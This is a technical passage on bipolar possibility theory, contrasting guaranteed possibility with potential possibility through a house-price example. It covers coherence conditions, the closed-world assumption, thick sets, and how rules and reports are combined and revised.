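A report of the form "A is possible to degree β" is a *possibility-qualified* statement, and it becomes the constraint Δ(A) ≥ β. Every state in A must then have a support of at least β. Many functions satisfy the constraint, and the principle of *maximal specificity* selects the lowest of them, which gives

- degree β to every state in A, and
- degree 0 to every other state.

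With several reports, each sets its own lower limit on δ. The lowest function that respects all the limits takes the highest one at each state:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale in band 3, strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale in band 5, strength 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both reports (maximum) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Rules combine by the minimum and reports by the maximum because both keep the agent as close as possible to knowing nothing. The agent gives π the highest degrees the rules allow, excluding nothing without a reason, and gives δ the lowest degrees the reports allow, treating nothing as guaranteed possible without a report. Benferhat and colleagues present both as one principle of minimal commitment: "do not represent more information than you have".

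The bottom row again breaks down into nested statements, Δ({3}) ≥ 1 and Δ({3, 5}) ≥ 0.6. The support for a state is the highest degree among the statements whose set contains it. A further report can raise δ but never lower it. Lower limits can never contradict one another, because a function with the value 1 everywhere satisfies them all. They can conflict only with the rules, as in band 5, where the support of 0.6 exceeds the possibility of 0.3 that the rules allow.

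The maximum ignores repetition. If ten moderately reliable people each report a sale in band 5 with strength 0.6, the support for band 5 remains 0.6. That is sensible if all ten heard the story from the same neighbour, but it discards evidence if they witnessed ten different sales. If 0.6 is read as the probability that a report is true, the probability that at least one of two independent reports is true is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. *An overview of the asymmetric bipolar representation of positive and negative information* allows for this by describing the accumulation of positive information as "disjunctive or even cumulative". However, a cumulative rule needs numbers that can be multiplied and some knowledge of whether the sources are independent, while the maximum needs only an ordered scale.

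### What 0 and 1 mean on the two scales

The same numbers have different meanings in π and δ:

| Degree | in π | in δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing known counts against the state | evidence fully establishes that the state is possible |
| 0 | the state is ruled out | nobody has reported the state so far |

Every state starts with π = 1 and δ = 0, and an agent needs a reason to lower π or raise δ, so the informative end of the scale is 0 for π and 1 for δ. Dubois and Prade call π = 1 potential possibility and δ = 0 potential impossibility, where "potential" means that new information may still change the degree. Total ignorance is π = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) together with δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

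Band 4 has the uninformative degree on both scales, π = 1 and δ = 0. Band 6 also has δ = 0, but its π is 0, so the agent has a reason to reject it. The value of δ alone does not distinguish the two bands.

δ can be 0 for every state, which just means that there are no reports, so it needs no counterpart to the requirement that some state have π = 1. Benferhat and colleagues and *Nonmonotonic Desires* instead assume that at least one state has δ = 0. A and "not A" then cannot both have positive guaranteed possibility, since that state belongs to one of them. The assumption makes sense for desires, because wanting everything equally would amount to wanting nothing in particular. It makes less sense for observations. In a city with documented sales in all six bands, prices above 300,000 euros and prices below it are both possible for sure, without any inconsistency. Benferhat and colleagues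 point out that the assumption can always be met by adding an extra state, so it is a technical device and does not restrict what people may observe.

### Doubtful, outdated and vague reports

According to *Not impossible vs. guaranteed possible in fusion and revision*, both rules and case reports can be uncertain. The less reliable sale in band 5 either took place or did not. If it did, a price in band 5 is fully possible, and if the witness invented it, the report supports nothing. So 0.6 is the degree of trust in the report, not a sign that such a price is only "fairly possible", and δ assigns this degree to the state.

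Suppose the witness later admits to having made up the sale. Because δ is a maximum, the report can't simply be subtracted from it, so the agent has to delete the report from the list and recompute δ. A second report of a sale in band 5, with strength 0.4, would not have affected δ while the first one stood, but it would determine the band's degree after the retraction. A system that has to handle retractions must therefore store the reports as well as δ.

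Suppose the reliable sale in band 3 took place twenty years ago, before prices in the district doubled. The sale proves that a price in band 3 was possible then. Whether it is possible now depends on the assumption that conditions have not changed in any way that matters, and the sale is no evidence for that. The agent could lower the strength of old reports, but then a degree of 0.6 might mean either a doubtful witness, which calls for checking the record, or an old sale, which calls for looking for newer ones. It is cleaner to make the year part of the state, so that "band 3, twenty years ago" has full support and "band 3, this year" has none, though this leaves many more states without support. Even a recent sale has to be carried over from one house to another, so "possible for sure" is always conditional on the new case being enough like the old one.

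Somebody reliably reports that a house sold for "between 300,000 and 500,000 euros", which covers price bands 4 and 5. The report establishes that prices in one of these bands are possible for sure, without establishing which, so it justifies only the condition that δ(4) or δ(5) equals 1. Writing Δ({4, 5}) ≥ 1 would be too strong, because it would make prices in both bands possible for sure. Two lowest functions satisfy the weaker condition, one with the support in band 4 and the other with it in band 5. An agent who must choose a single δ can either leave both bands at 0 and lose the report's information, or merge the bands into one state, which the report then fully supports.

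Guaranteed possibility always depends in this way on how finely the modeller divides the states. Suppose the reliable sale in band 3 was at 210,000 euros, and the modeller splits the band at 250,000. The lower half keeps δ = 1 and the upper half has δ = 0, so the guaranteed possibility of a price between 200,000 and 300,000 drops from 1 to 0, although no information has changed. Π and N for that range stay the same, because both halves inherit π = 1. If every euro were a separate state, hardly any range would be possible for sure. The choice of bands therefore also determines how far a single sale counts as evidence for nearby prices.

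Dubois and Prade hold that "A is possible to degree β" often means that any realisation of A is possible to degree β. Their example is "it is possible that the museum is open this afternoon". Taken literally, this analysis is very demanding. Suppose a neighbour makes this remark because she has found the museum open on similar afternoons. The museum could be open during a strike, or open only to school groups, and she has no evidence for either. If the states include such details, the guaranteed possibility of "open" is 0 and her remark is false. It is true only if the states distinguish no more than she has checked, for instance if "open" and "closed" are the only two. If the states are hours and she has never visited after four o'clock, she can vouch only for the early afternoon.

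The same sentence can also mean only that the speaker knows of no closure, so a listener has to ask the speaker's reason for saying it before writing it as a constraint on Δ.

### Absence of evidence and the closed-world assumption

Nobody has reported a sale in band 4, so maximal specificity gives it the degree 0, which in π means impossibility. An obvious objection is that this seems to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Dubois and Prade's wording lends the objection some support. They describe a situation not yet observed as "tentatively considered as impossible" and compare the principle to the closed-world assumption of databases.

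Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named and formally defined that assumption, under which a fact is false if the database does not imply it. In Reiter's airline example, someone who finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is no such flight. Without the assumption, a database of positive facts is of little use for answering negative questions. Reiter illustrates this with a database of four teachers, two of whom are recorded as teaching student B. Ordinary logic does not let us conclude that the other two do not teach B, because their entries might have been omitted, but the closed-world assumption does.

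Reiter stated explicitly that this requires total knowledge of the domain. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give an example where that condition fails. A knowledge base lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenship, so closed-world reasoning would wrongly deny that she was French. Under the *open-world assumption*, on which most web-scale knowledge bases rely, whether she was French is unknown, but so is whether she was Australian. Razniewski and colleagues regard both assumptions as extreme. They describe intermediate approaches, in which curators mark parts of a database as complete, or a program compares the number of entries with a total found in a text, such as the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

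The closed-world assumption adds negative facts to the database, so a user who asks about a flight that is not listed gets the answer "no". Maximal specificity does not have this effect as long as δ is used only to measure what the reports support. The degree δ(4) = 0 is correct because the reports do not support band 4 at all. Impossibility is measured by π, and π(4) = 1, so band 4 is not ruled out. *An overview of the asymmetric bipolar representation* makes the general point that what is supposedly not impossible may never be observed. *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (2026) cites the slogan, popularised by Carl Sagan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It uses the slogan to argue for a theory with both kinds of degree, because such a theory does not reduce disbelief to a lack of belief.

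So the objection applies to δ used alone, but not to the pair of distributions. A system that stores only reported cases and rejects everything with δ = 0 makes the closed-world assumption, even if its designers did not intend it. Calling the rejections tentative does not protect users, because they see only that a case was rejected.

Flights and prices also differ in what a complete record shows. An airline's schedule determines which flights exist, so if a complete schedule doesn't list flight 103, there is no such flight. A complete register of last year's house sales with none in band 4 would establish that nobody sold a house in that band last year, but not that nobody could have. Even a perfect record of cases therefore doesn't show what is impossible without a further rule.

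Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent. If a database contains only "P holds of a or of b", it implies neither that P holds of a nor that it holds of b. Under the assumption, both are then false, which contradicts the database. The vague sale "in band 4 or band 5" leads to the same contradiction. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in *Horn* databases, whose statements never conclude with an "or" of this kind. Statements of guaranteed possibility avoid the problem in a similar way, because each one guarantees that every state in a set is possible, not just some unspecified member of it.

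The objection still has some force when both distributions are used. Two known sales, neither in band 4, are little evidence about band 4. If there were two thousand recorded sales, with hundreds in band 3, hundreds in band 5 and none in band 4, the gap would be good evidence that something prevents prices in band 4, perhaps a tax that applies only to that range. In both cases δ(4) is 0. An agent who wants to conclude that something prevents these prices has to add a rule that lowers π(4), and must base that rule on the number of sales and how they were collected, neither of which δ records.

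## How the two notions fit together

Suppose the owner of the house shows the buyer the sale contract, and the price on it lies in band 3. Every other band is now impossible for this house, so π should fall to 0 in band 5. But the contract gives no reason to doubt the reported sale in band 5, so δ(5) should stay at 0.6. The pair (δ, π) would then contain evidence for a price that the buyer knows to be impossible, although the buyer has made no mistake.

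The two distributions conflict because they now describe different things. After the contract, π describes the price of one house, whereas the report shows what houses in the district can sell for. Benferhat and colleagues word both kinds of statement as claims about the actual state, so a statement of guaranteed possibility presents every state in a set as a candidate for the actual one. This causes no trouble until the agent learns something about the particular house. For δ and π to remain consistent after such news, both must be about the district.

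### An unknown range of prices

A house has one price, but a district has a set R of feasible price bands, which are all the bands in which a house there can sell. The agent does not know which set R is. δ(s) is then the degree to which the agent is certain that band s belongs to R, and π(s) is the degree to which the agent's knowledge allows s to belong to R. Dubois and Prade studied unknown sets of this kind in their 1988 paper "On Incomplete Conjunctive Information".

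The word "conjunctive" refers to one of two ways to read a set. Dubois, Jaulin and Prade, in *Thick sets, multiple-valued mappings, and possibility theory*, call a set *ontic* if it is an actual entity made up of all its elements together, and *epistemic* if it lists mutually exclusive candidates for one value. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call these readings conjunctive and disjunctive, respectively. Lecture slides from BFAS (2025), a society for research on belief functions, give an example of each. If all we know about someone's nationality is that it belongs to {Spanish, Portuguese, Italian}, the set is incomplete information, because only one member is correct. The complete set of languages a person speaks is precise information about something complex.

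R is like the list of languages, since all its bands are feasible. The agent's knowledge of R is an epistemic set whose members are whole ranges. In the house example, the certain information is the rule that prices lie in bands 2 to 5 and the reliable sale in band 3. From this alone, R must contain band 3 and nothing outside {2, 3, 4, 5}. Bands 2, 4 and 5 can each be in or out, so there are eight candidate ranges, from {3} to {2, 3, 4, 5}.

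As long as the agent knows nothing special about a particular house, π also describes its price, because the house can sell only at a price in R. Once the owner shows the contract, that house needs its own distribution, and (δ, π) stays the same.

There can be too many possible states of knowledge about an unknown set to manage. Six bands allow 2⁶ = 64 ranges, and in general the agent's knowledge could be any collection of these ranges, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states of knowledge. Denoeux, Younes and Abdallah (2010), in *Representing uncertainty on set-valued variables using belief functions*, address this problem for variables such as the faults present in a machine or the topics of a text. They restrict the knowledge to two lists, the values that the variable certainly takes and those that it certainly does not. Each value is then in, out or unknown, so six bands give only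 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

The same three statuses occur in tables that record which objects have which attributes. Dubois (2026), in *Incomplete information, three-valued logics and formal concept analysis*, notes that some authors take a blank cell in such a table to mean that the object lacks the attribute, while others take it to mean that nobody knows whether the object has it. Dubois argues for using three kinds of cell, to record positive information, negative information and ignorance. Each row then describes an unknown set by what certainly belongs to it and what certainly does not, as the reports and the rules do for R.

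### Sets with an inner and an outer bound

Dubois, Jaulin and Prade call an unknown set a *thick set* if all we know about it is one set that it certainly contains and another that certainly contains it. Their example has two goats, each tied to a stake by a ten-metre rope. All anyone knows about the position of each stake is a rectangle that contains it. A patch of grass is surely within a goat's reach if the goat can get there from every possible position of its stake, and possibly within reach if the goat can get there from at least one.

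Suppose a goat on a straight path can go 10 metres either way from its stake, which is somewhere between the 0-metre and the 6-metre mark. If the stake is at 0, the goat can reach everything from −10 to 10, and if it is at 6, everything from −4 to 16. The goat can therefore surely reach the stretch from −4 to 10, and it cannot reach anything beyond −10 or 16. Its territory is 20 metres long wherever the stake is, so neither the inner bound, which is 14 metres long, nor the outer bound, which is 26 metres long, can be the territory. As Dubois and colleagues point out about their two goats, not every set between the bounds is a possible grazed area, and the thick set only encloses those that are.

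The pair (δ, π) loses information about the price range in the same way. Suppose the agent also knows that the range has no gaps. This rules out two of the eight candidates above, {3, 5} and {2, 3, 5}, because they skip band 4. The other six still have the inner bound {3} and the outer bound {2, 3, 4, 5}, so the pair doesn't change even though the agent knows more.

Knowing that R has no gaps can also make a band certain without a report. If R had no gaps and the report of a sale in band 5 were as reliable as the one in band 3, every candidate for R would have to contain bands 3, 4 and 5. Someone who uses δ to grade what surely belongs to R would then have to raise δ(4), while someone who uses δ to record reports would have to leave it at 0. The house example assumes nothing about gaps, since a tax or a local habit of rounding prices could create one, so δ can serve both purposes there.

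### The coherence condition

The *coherence condition* requires that

δ(s) ≤ π(s) for every state s.

Dubois and Prade justify this condition in their survey of possibility theory on the grounds that observed information should not be impossible. They apply it to preferences as well, where an option that somebody positively wants should not be unfeasible. For the price range, the condition prevents the agent from both treating a band as surely inside R and excluding it.

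The condition holds if, for every degree above 0, each band that δ supports to at least that degree is also left open by π to at least that degree. In the house example, bands 3 and 5 have δ of at least 0.6, but bands 3 and 4 have π of at least 0.6. The degrees for band 5 are therefore incoherent, and the agent has to lower its δ or raise its π.

Band 4 satisfies the condition with the largest possible difference between the two values, 0 and 1. Coherence sets no minimum for δ, so an agent with no reports is coherent whatever the rules are.

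The condition can also be stated in terms of certainty. If π(5) = 0.3, the agent is certain to degree 0.7 that band 5 lies outside the range. If δ(5) = 0.6 is the certainty that it lies inside, the two certainties add up to 1.3, but coherence requires a sum of at most 1. An agent can therefore coherently be 0.7 certain that band 5 is outside the range and 0.3 certain that it is inside. Necessity measures do not allow this combination, since N(A) and N(not A) cannot both be positive.

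### When one distribution covers the candidate ranges

A stricter condition follows if the agent has a single epistemic state about the whole range. Benferhat and colleagues mention that a pair can arise this way, when an agent starts with a possibility distribution over sets of states and approximates it from above and from below by distributions over single states.

Let ρ(R) be the possibility that R is the real range. Some candidate must have ρ = 1, because normalisation applies to ranges as it does to single states. The possibility that band s belongs to the range, and the certainty that it does, are

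- π(s) = the highest ρ(R) among the ranges that contain s, and
- δ(s) = 1 − the highest ρ(R) among the ranges that do not contain s.

Now pick a candidate with ρ = 1 and call it R*. If s is in R*, then π(s) = 1. If s is not in R*, then δ(s) = 1 − 1 = 0. Every band falls under one of these two cases, so

if δ(s) > 0, then π(s) = 1.

A band with any positive support must be fully possible. Dubois, Jaulin and Prade call pairs with this property *twofold fuzzy sets* and distinguish them from pairs that are merely nested.

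The converse also holds. For any pair π and δ that meets the stricter condition, let ρ(R) be the lowest of the values π(s) for bands s in R and 1 − δ(s) for bands s outside R. The set of all bands with π = 1 then has ρ = 1, since every band outside it has δ = 0. So ρ is normalised, and the two formulas above return the original π and δ.

If δ(5) is lowered to 0.3, the house example becomes coherent but doesn't satisfy the stricter condition. The agent's information then limits the eight candidates as follows, and every other range gets 0.

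| Candidate ranges | Limit from the rules | Limit from the reports | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3}, {3, 4} | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| {3, 5}, {3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

No candidate has ρ = 1, so the information as a whole is inconsistent to degree 0.3. With the original δ(5) = 0.6, the highest ρ would be 0.4. To have a single consistent epistemic state, an agent must either drop the report about band 5 completely, so that δ(5) = 0, or give up the less firm rule for that band, so that π(5) = 1.

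Which condition to impose depends on what the degrees measure. The stricter condition applies if each band is either in the range or not, the degrees measure certainty in the sense of necessity measures, and the agent has pooled the rules and the reports into one body of knowledge. The weaker condition is enough in at least two other cases.

Possibility itself can come in degrees. In Zadeh's example, the ease with which Hans can eat seven eggs has degree 0.4. Someone who does not know this figure might still know that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Then δ(7) = 0.3 and π(7) = 0.5 describe the situation correctly, and raising π(7) to 1 would be a mistake. The unknown is now a fuzzy set, with lower limit δ and upper limit π.

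The other case concerns limits on a probability. Suppose the range is {3, 4} with probability 0.7 and {3, 4, 5} with probability 0.3. Band 5 is then in the range with probability 0.3, which is consistent with both the less firm rule and a support of 0.3. A probability can be split between "inside" and "outside", whereas a normalised possibility distribution must leave at least one of them fully possible.

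Dubois and Prade impose only the weaker condition, which suits a system that keeps rules and reports as separate records and checks them for open conflict. But in the house example, the 0.6 is the degree of trust in a report of a sale, and the sale either happened or did not. An agent who wants one consistent view of the district should therefore aim for the stricter condition.

Even correct limits do not justify calculating band by band. *Making sense of higher order fuzzy sets* argues that combining unknown sets through the limits on each element makes little sense.

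Band 4, for example, has the limits 0 and 1 for membership in R, and the same limits for membership in the set of bands outside R. Joining the two sets band by band gives band 4 the limits 0 and 1 again, as though it might not belong to the union. But it certainly does, because every band is either in R or outside it.

### Two readings of guaranteed possibility

In their survey of possibilistic logic, Dubois and Prade compute Δ from π and describe the result as a degree of evidential support. Band 4 shows why this description fits only the minimum over δ.

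| What the agent knows about band 4 | Δ({4}) from δ | Δ({4}) from π |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| a certain rule excludes it | 0 | 0 |
| a reliable report documents a sale there | 1 | 1 |

An agent who knows nothing has π = 1 everywhere, so Δ computed from π is 1 for every event. This value can't be a degree of evidence, because total ignorance would then count as perfect evidence for everything. It means only that the agent has excluded nothing in the event. When δ and π form a coherent pair, Δ computed from δ never exceeds Δ computed from π.

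The minimum over π can properly serve as a second way to specify the same distribution. The rules about house prices determine π by setting upper bounds on it. Two lower bounds give the same π: every band in {3, 4} is possible to degree 1, and every band in {2, 3, 4, 5} to at least degree 0.3. The lowest function that satisfies both is (0, 0.3, 1, 1, 0.3, 0). For a single distribution, Dubois and Prade leave the choice between the two forms to convenience. They require separate bases for positive and negative information where the difference matters, as with actual prices and the prices that regulations allow.

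When the epistemic state is a plain set E, N(A) = 1 means that E lies inside A. If Δ is computed from π, Δ(A) = 1 means that A lies inside E. When both hold, A is exactly what the agent knows, so computing Δ from π is useful for reasoning about ignorance. In the rest of this section, Δ is again computed from δ.

### An inequality for all four measures

The unknown range R gives each of the four measures a simple meaning. For information without intermediate degrees:

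| Measure | What the value 1 means |
|---|---|
| N(A) | every price in the range lies in A |
| Δ(A) | every band in A belongs to the range |
| Π(A) | some price in the range may lie in A |
| ∇(A) | some band outside A may not belong to the range |

N and Δ guarantee something about the range, while Π and ∇ only leave something open. Benferhat and colleagues state that, for a coherent pair, neither guarantee can exceed either of the weaker values:

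max(N(A), Δ(A)) ≤ min(Π(A), ∇(A)).

The proof relies on three assumptions: π is normalised, at least one state has δ = 0, and the event A is neither empty nor universal (true in every state). It consists of four comparisons.

- **N(A) ≤ Π(A).** Because π is normalised, any event with a positive N has Π = 1.
- **Δ(A) ≤ Π(A).** A contains at least one state s. By coherence, Δ(A) ≤ δ(s) ≤ π(s) ≤ Π(A).
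- **N(A) ≤ ∇(A).** Since A is not universal, "not A" contains at least one state, and the previous argument gives Δ(not A) ≤ Π(not A). Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the order and gives the result.
- **Δ(A) ≤ ∇(A).** Because some state has δ = 0, Δ(A) and Δ(not A) cannot both be positive. So either Δ(A) = 0 or ∇(A) = 1.

The original house prices violate the inequality, because the event "band 5" has Δ = 0.6 and Π = 0.3. Its opposite also fails, with N = 0.7 and ∇ = 0.4. After lowering δ(5) to 0.3, the highest value that coherence allows, the agent gets these values:

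| Event | N | Δ | Π | ∇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| band 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| band 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| band 3 or 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| any band except 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| any band except 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| any band at all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inequality holds in the first five rows, with equality for "band 3", "band 5", "any band except 5" and "any band except 3". It fails in the last row because the convention about the empty event makes the universal event's ∇ 0. It also fails for the empty event, whose Δ of 1 exceeds its Π of 0.

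Only the comparison between Δ and ∇ depends on the requirement that some state have δ = 0. In a city with documented sales in all six bands, "band 3" has Δ = 1 but ∇ = 0, because the other five bands are also supported. The other three comparisons still hold there.

Benferhat and colleagues describe the four measures as unrelated apart from the inequality. In the table, the event "band 3" has the highest Δ but has N = 0.

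### More possible and better informed

Each band now has two degrees, which give two natural ways to compare bands. Benferhat and colleagues define both for events, and the definitions work the same way for single states.

- One pair is *more possible* than another if neither its δ nor its π is lower, and at least one of them is higher.
- One pair is *better informed* than another if its δ is at least as high and its π at least as low, and the two pairs differ. The interval from δ to π then lies inside the other interval.

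With δ(5) = 0.3, the bands have these pairs:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (δ, π) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0) |

Band 3 is the most possible, and bands 1 and 6 are the least possible. Band 4 is more possible than band 2, because nothing counts against it. But the ordering does not rank band 4 against band 5, which has more support but also has something counting against it. An agent who needs to know which of the two is the better bet must decide whether support or the absence of objections counts for more.

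Band 4 ranks lowest by information, since the agent is better informed in every other band. Bands 1 and 3 rank equally, because the agent has settled the status of both, although in opposite ways. The coherence condition excludes the pair (1, 0), which would rank above all the others because it describes a state that is both surely possible and surely impossible. Among events, only the empty one has these values. Benferhat and colleagues note that the two orderings together form a *bilattice*, an algebraic structure introduced by Matthew Ginsberg.

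The stricter condition removes the tie between bands 4 and 5. It allows only pairs with δ = 0 or π = 1, which lie on a single line from (0, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 1), so any two can be compared in possibility. One number could then record both degrees, while the weaker condition requires two. The number would be 0 for "surely outside", 1 for "surely inside" and 1/2 for a band like 4. Dubois, Jaulin and Prade represent a thick set by these three values. A single column works only if the reader knows that degrees below 1/2 measure how far the rules exclude a band and degrees above 1/2 measure how far reports support it.

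The information ordering also shows why the two specificity rules are one principle. Rules set upper limits on π, and reports set lower limits on δ. Every admissible pair has a π at least as low and a δ at least as high as these limits, so the pair that equals the limits is the least informed. *Minimal commitment* means choosing that pair.

Benferhat and colleagues apply the principle to events as well. Suppose an agent has stored only the values (Δ, Π) of two events, A and B, and has lost the distributions. The laws for "or" give the pair for "A or B" exactly. For "A and B", the stored values give only limits: Δ is at least the higher of the two Δs, and Π is at most the lower of the two Πs. Minimal commitment selects these limits as the estimate. With the adjusted house prices, "band 3 or 5" has (0.3, 1) and "band 3 or 4" has (0, 1), so the agent would give their conjunction, "band 3", the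 pair (0.3, 1). The distributions give it (1, 1). The estimate does not contradict the true pair, but it is less informative because the agent no longer has the distributions.

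## Combining and revising the two kinds of information

An agent usually learns about a district's prices from several sources at different times. Two estate agents and a bank may each offer rules, while a sales register and a few neighbours supply cases. To merge this information into one pair (δ, π), the agent gives each price band the lowest π and the highest δ from any source.

Uninformed sources show why the two operations differ. Someone who knows no rules gives every band π = 1. The minimum keeps everybody else's exclusions, whereas the maximum would let this one person cancel them all. Someone who has heard of no sales gives every band δ = 0. In this case the maximum keeps the other reports, and the minimum would erase them, even though a neighbour's ignorance of the sale in band 3 doesn't show that it never happened.

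As information comes in, π can therefore only fall and δ can only rise. Benferhat and colleagues describe the growth of δ as data accumulation. In band 4, where δ = 0 and π = 1, either degree can still change. In band 5, δ already exceeds π. This can happen even if every source is coherent by itself. An estate agent who supplies only the two rules satisfies δ ≤ π, and so does a neighbour who supplies only the sale in band 5. The conflict appears only when their information is combined, so checking each source separately would miss it.

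### Two ways to settle the clash in band 5

The report supports band 5 to degree 0.6, but the rules limit its possibility to 0.3. If observations have priority, the agent raises π(5) to 0.6, the lowest value consistent with the report. The highest possibility outside bands 3 and 4 is then 0.6, so N({3, 4}) falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If rules have priority, the agent lowers δ(5) to 0.3, the highest value the rules allow.

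| | π(5) | δ(5) | N({3, 4}) | Δ({3, 5}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Observations have priority | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rules have priority | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Dubois and Prade give general formulas for revision in their survey of possibility theory. They begin with an agent who has a coherent pair and must accept one new item of information. Primes mark the revised degrees.

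- A new report δ_new gives δ′ = max(δ, δ_new) and π′ = max(π, δ_new).
- A new rule π_new gives π′ = min(π, π_new) and δ′ = min(δ, π_new).

Each formula preserves coherence because, if δ is no higher than π, taking the maximum or minimum of each with the same third number cannot reverse their order.

These formulas always give priority to the newest item, so the result depends on the order in which items arrive. An agent who knows the rules and then hears of the sale in band 5 ends with 0.6 for both degrees. An agent who hears of the sale and then learns the less firm rule ends with 0.3 for both, although the two agents have the same information.

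To avoid this, the agent can fix the priority in advance. Dubois and Prade's formulas for a new pair (δ_new, π_new) are as follows.

- If observations have priority, δ′ = max(δ, δ_new) and π′ = max(min(π, π_new), δ′).
- If rules have priority, π′ = min(π, π_new) and δ′ = min(max(δ, δ_new), π′).

The agent merges each kind of information in the usual way and then moves the side without priority just far enough to remove the clash. The revised pair always satisfies δ′ ≤ π′, because π′ is the maximum of δ′ and another number when observations have priority, and δ′ is the minimum of π′ and another number when rules have priority. Dubois and Prade state the result for coherent inputs, but this argument does not need them to be coherent, so the formulas also repair a pair that was in conflict from the start, such as the one for the house prices.

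With a fixed priority, the order of arrival no longer matters. Suppose observations have priority and the report has already raised π(5) to 0.6. A later rule that caps π(5) at 0.1 lowers the minimum to 0.1, but applying the report again raises π(5) back to 0.6. The agent would have reached the same value by learning the rule first.

Both repairs restore only the weaker coherence condition, because band 5 keeps some support while its π stays below 1. The degree of the most possible candidate range rises from 0.4 before the revision to 0.6 if observations have priority and 0.7 if rules do, so the conflict is smaller but remains.

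### When observations or rules should have priority

Dubois and Prade find it natural to favour observations when very reliable ones contradict tentative knowledge. The sale in band 5 does not fit this description well, because the agent trusts the report to degree 0.6 and the rule to degree 0.7, yet the report overrides the rule. The formula does not compare these two degrees of trust, and any report with a strength above 0.3 would raise π(5).

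A sale in band 5 that the register fully documents would raise π(5) to 1 and reduce N({3, 4}) to 0. One such sale is enough to overturn the rule, even if it holds for most houses, because the rule as used in the example is about the range of feasible prices and allows no exceptions. If the estate agent meant that 70 per cent of houses sell in bands 3 and 4, a sale in band 5 does not contradict the statement, and the agent should not have written it as an upper limit on π for the whole district. Some conflicts between rules and cases come from this kind of mistranslation, and giving priority to either the rule or the case is not the right way to resolve them.

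Constraints should have priority over positive preferences, because wanting a cheap house by the sea does not make one available. *Bipolar possibility theory in preference modeling* therefore keeps the two in separate sets of formulas. Dubois and Prade give preferences as the case where this priority makes sense, but it can also make sense for knowledge. A completed sale cannot have a future date, so if a register of completed sales lists one dated next year, the entry is almost certainly a typing error, however reliable the register normally is.

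In such cases, whether the rule should have priority depends on what it is based on. The rule about future dates doesn't depend on past sales, but an estate agent's rule of thumb about prices usually does, so it deserves no more trust than those sales. If rules of thumb had priority, δ(5) would stay at 0.3 and N({3, 4}) at 0.7 even after ten thousand documented sales in band 5, and the agent could never learn from cases that the rule was wrong.

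An agent can also give firm rules priority over reports, and reports priority over tentative rules. The firm rule about bands 2 to 5 then caps δ, and the capped δ raises the limits that the tentative rule sets. Band 5 ends with 0.6 for both degrees, as it does when observations have priority. An equally strong report of a sale in band 6 would have no effect, since the firm rule excludes that band. This ordering needs only the same minimum and maximum operations, but somebody has to decide which rules are firm.

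### Contradictions among the rules alone

Rules can also contradict one another, with no report involved. Suppose a bank is certain to degree 0.8 that prices lie in band 2.

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present π | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bank's rule | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

No band is fully possible any more. In their survey of possibilistic logic, Dubois and Prade measure such a conflict by its *inconsistency level*, which is 1 minus the highest remaining degree. Here the highest degree is 0.3, so the inconsistency level is 0.7. The measures also stop making sense, because N({3, 4}) is still 0.7 but Π({3, 4}) is 0.2, which makes the event more certain than it is possible.

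The formulas for revising a pair do not solve this problem and can hide it. If observations have priority and the agent applies the formula directly, the sale in band 3 raises π(3) from 0.2 to 1. The result, (0, 0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0), looks consistent because it has a fully possible band, and it does not show that the bank and the estate agent disagree. Dubois and Prade therefore require the agent to resolve contradictions among the rules, by some suitable renormalisation, before revising the pair.

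Renormalising restores a band with degree 1, and the two forms of conditioning suggest different ways to do this. On an ordinal scale the agent raises only the highest degree, which gives (0, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0). On a numerical scale the agent can divide every degree by 0.3, which gives about (0, 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0). Band 2 has necessity 0.8 in the ordinal result, as the bank said, but only 0.33 after the division. The choice between them depends partly on whether the agent treats the uncertain input as a constraint, a distinction that Dubois and Prade (2013) draw in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* when they study changes to π alone. If the bank's rule is a constraint that the new state must satisfy, division fails here.

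Both methods favour the bank because its degree of certainty is higher. An agent who thinks that either the bank or the estate agent is wrong, without knowing which, should take the maximum of the two distributions. For the bank's rule and the less firm rule, the maximum gives N({2, 3, 4}) = 0.7, so the agent is certain only to degree 0.7, the lower of the two degrees, that one of the statements holds. The firm rule still excludes bands 1 and 6.

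Taking this maximum raises π(2) to 1, which removes an objection to band 2 but gives no evidence that a house has ever sold there, so δ(2) remains 0.

### Masses and commonality in evidence theory

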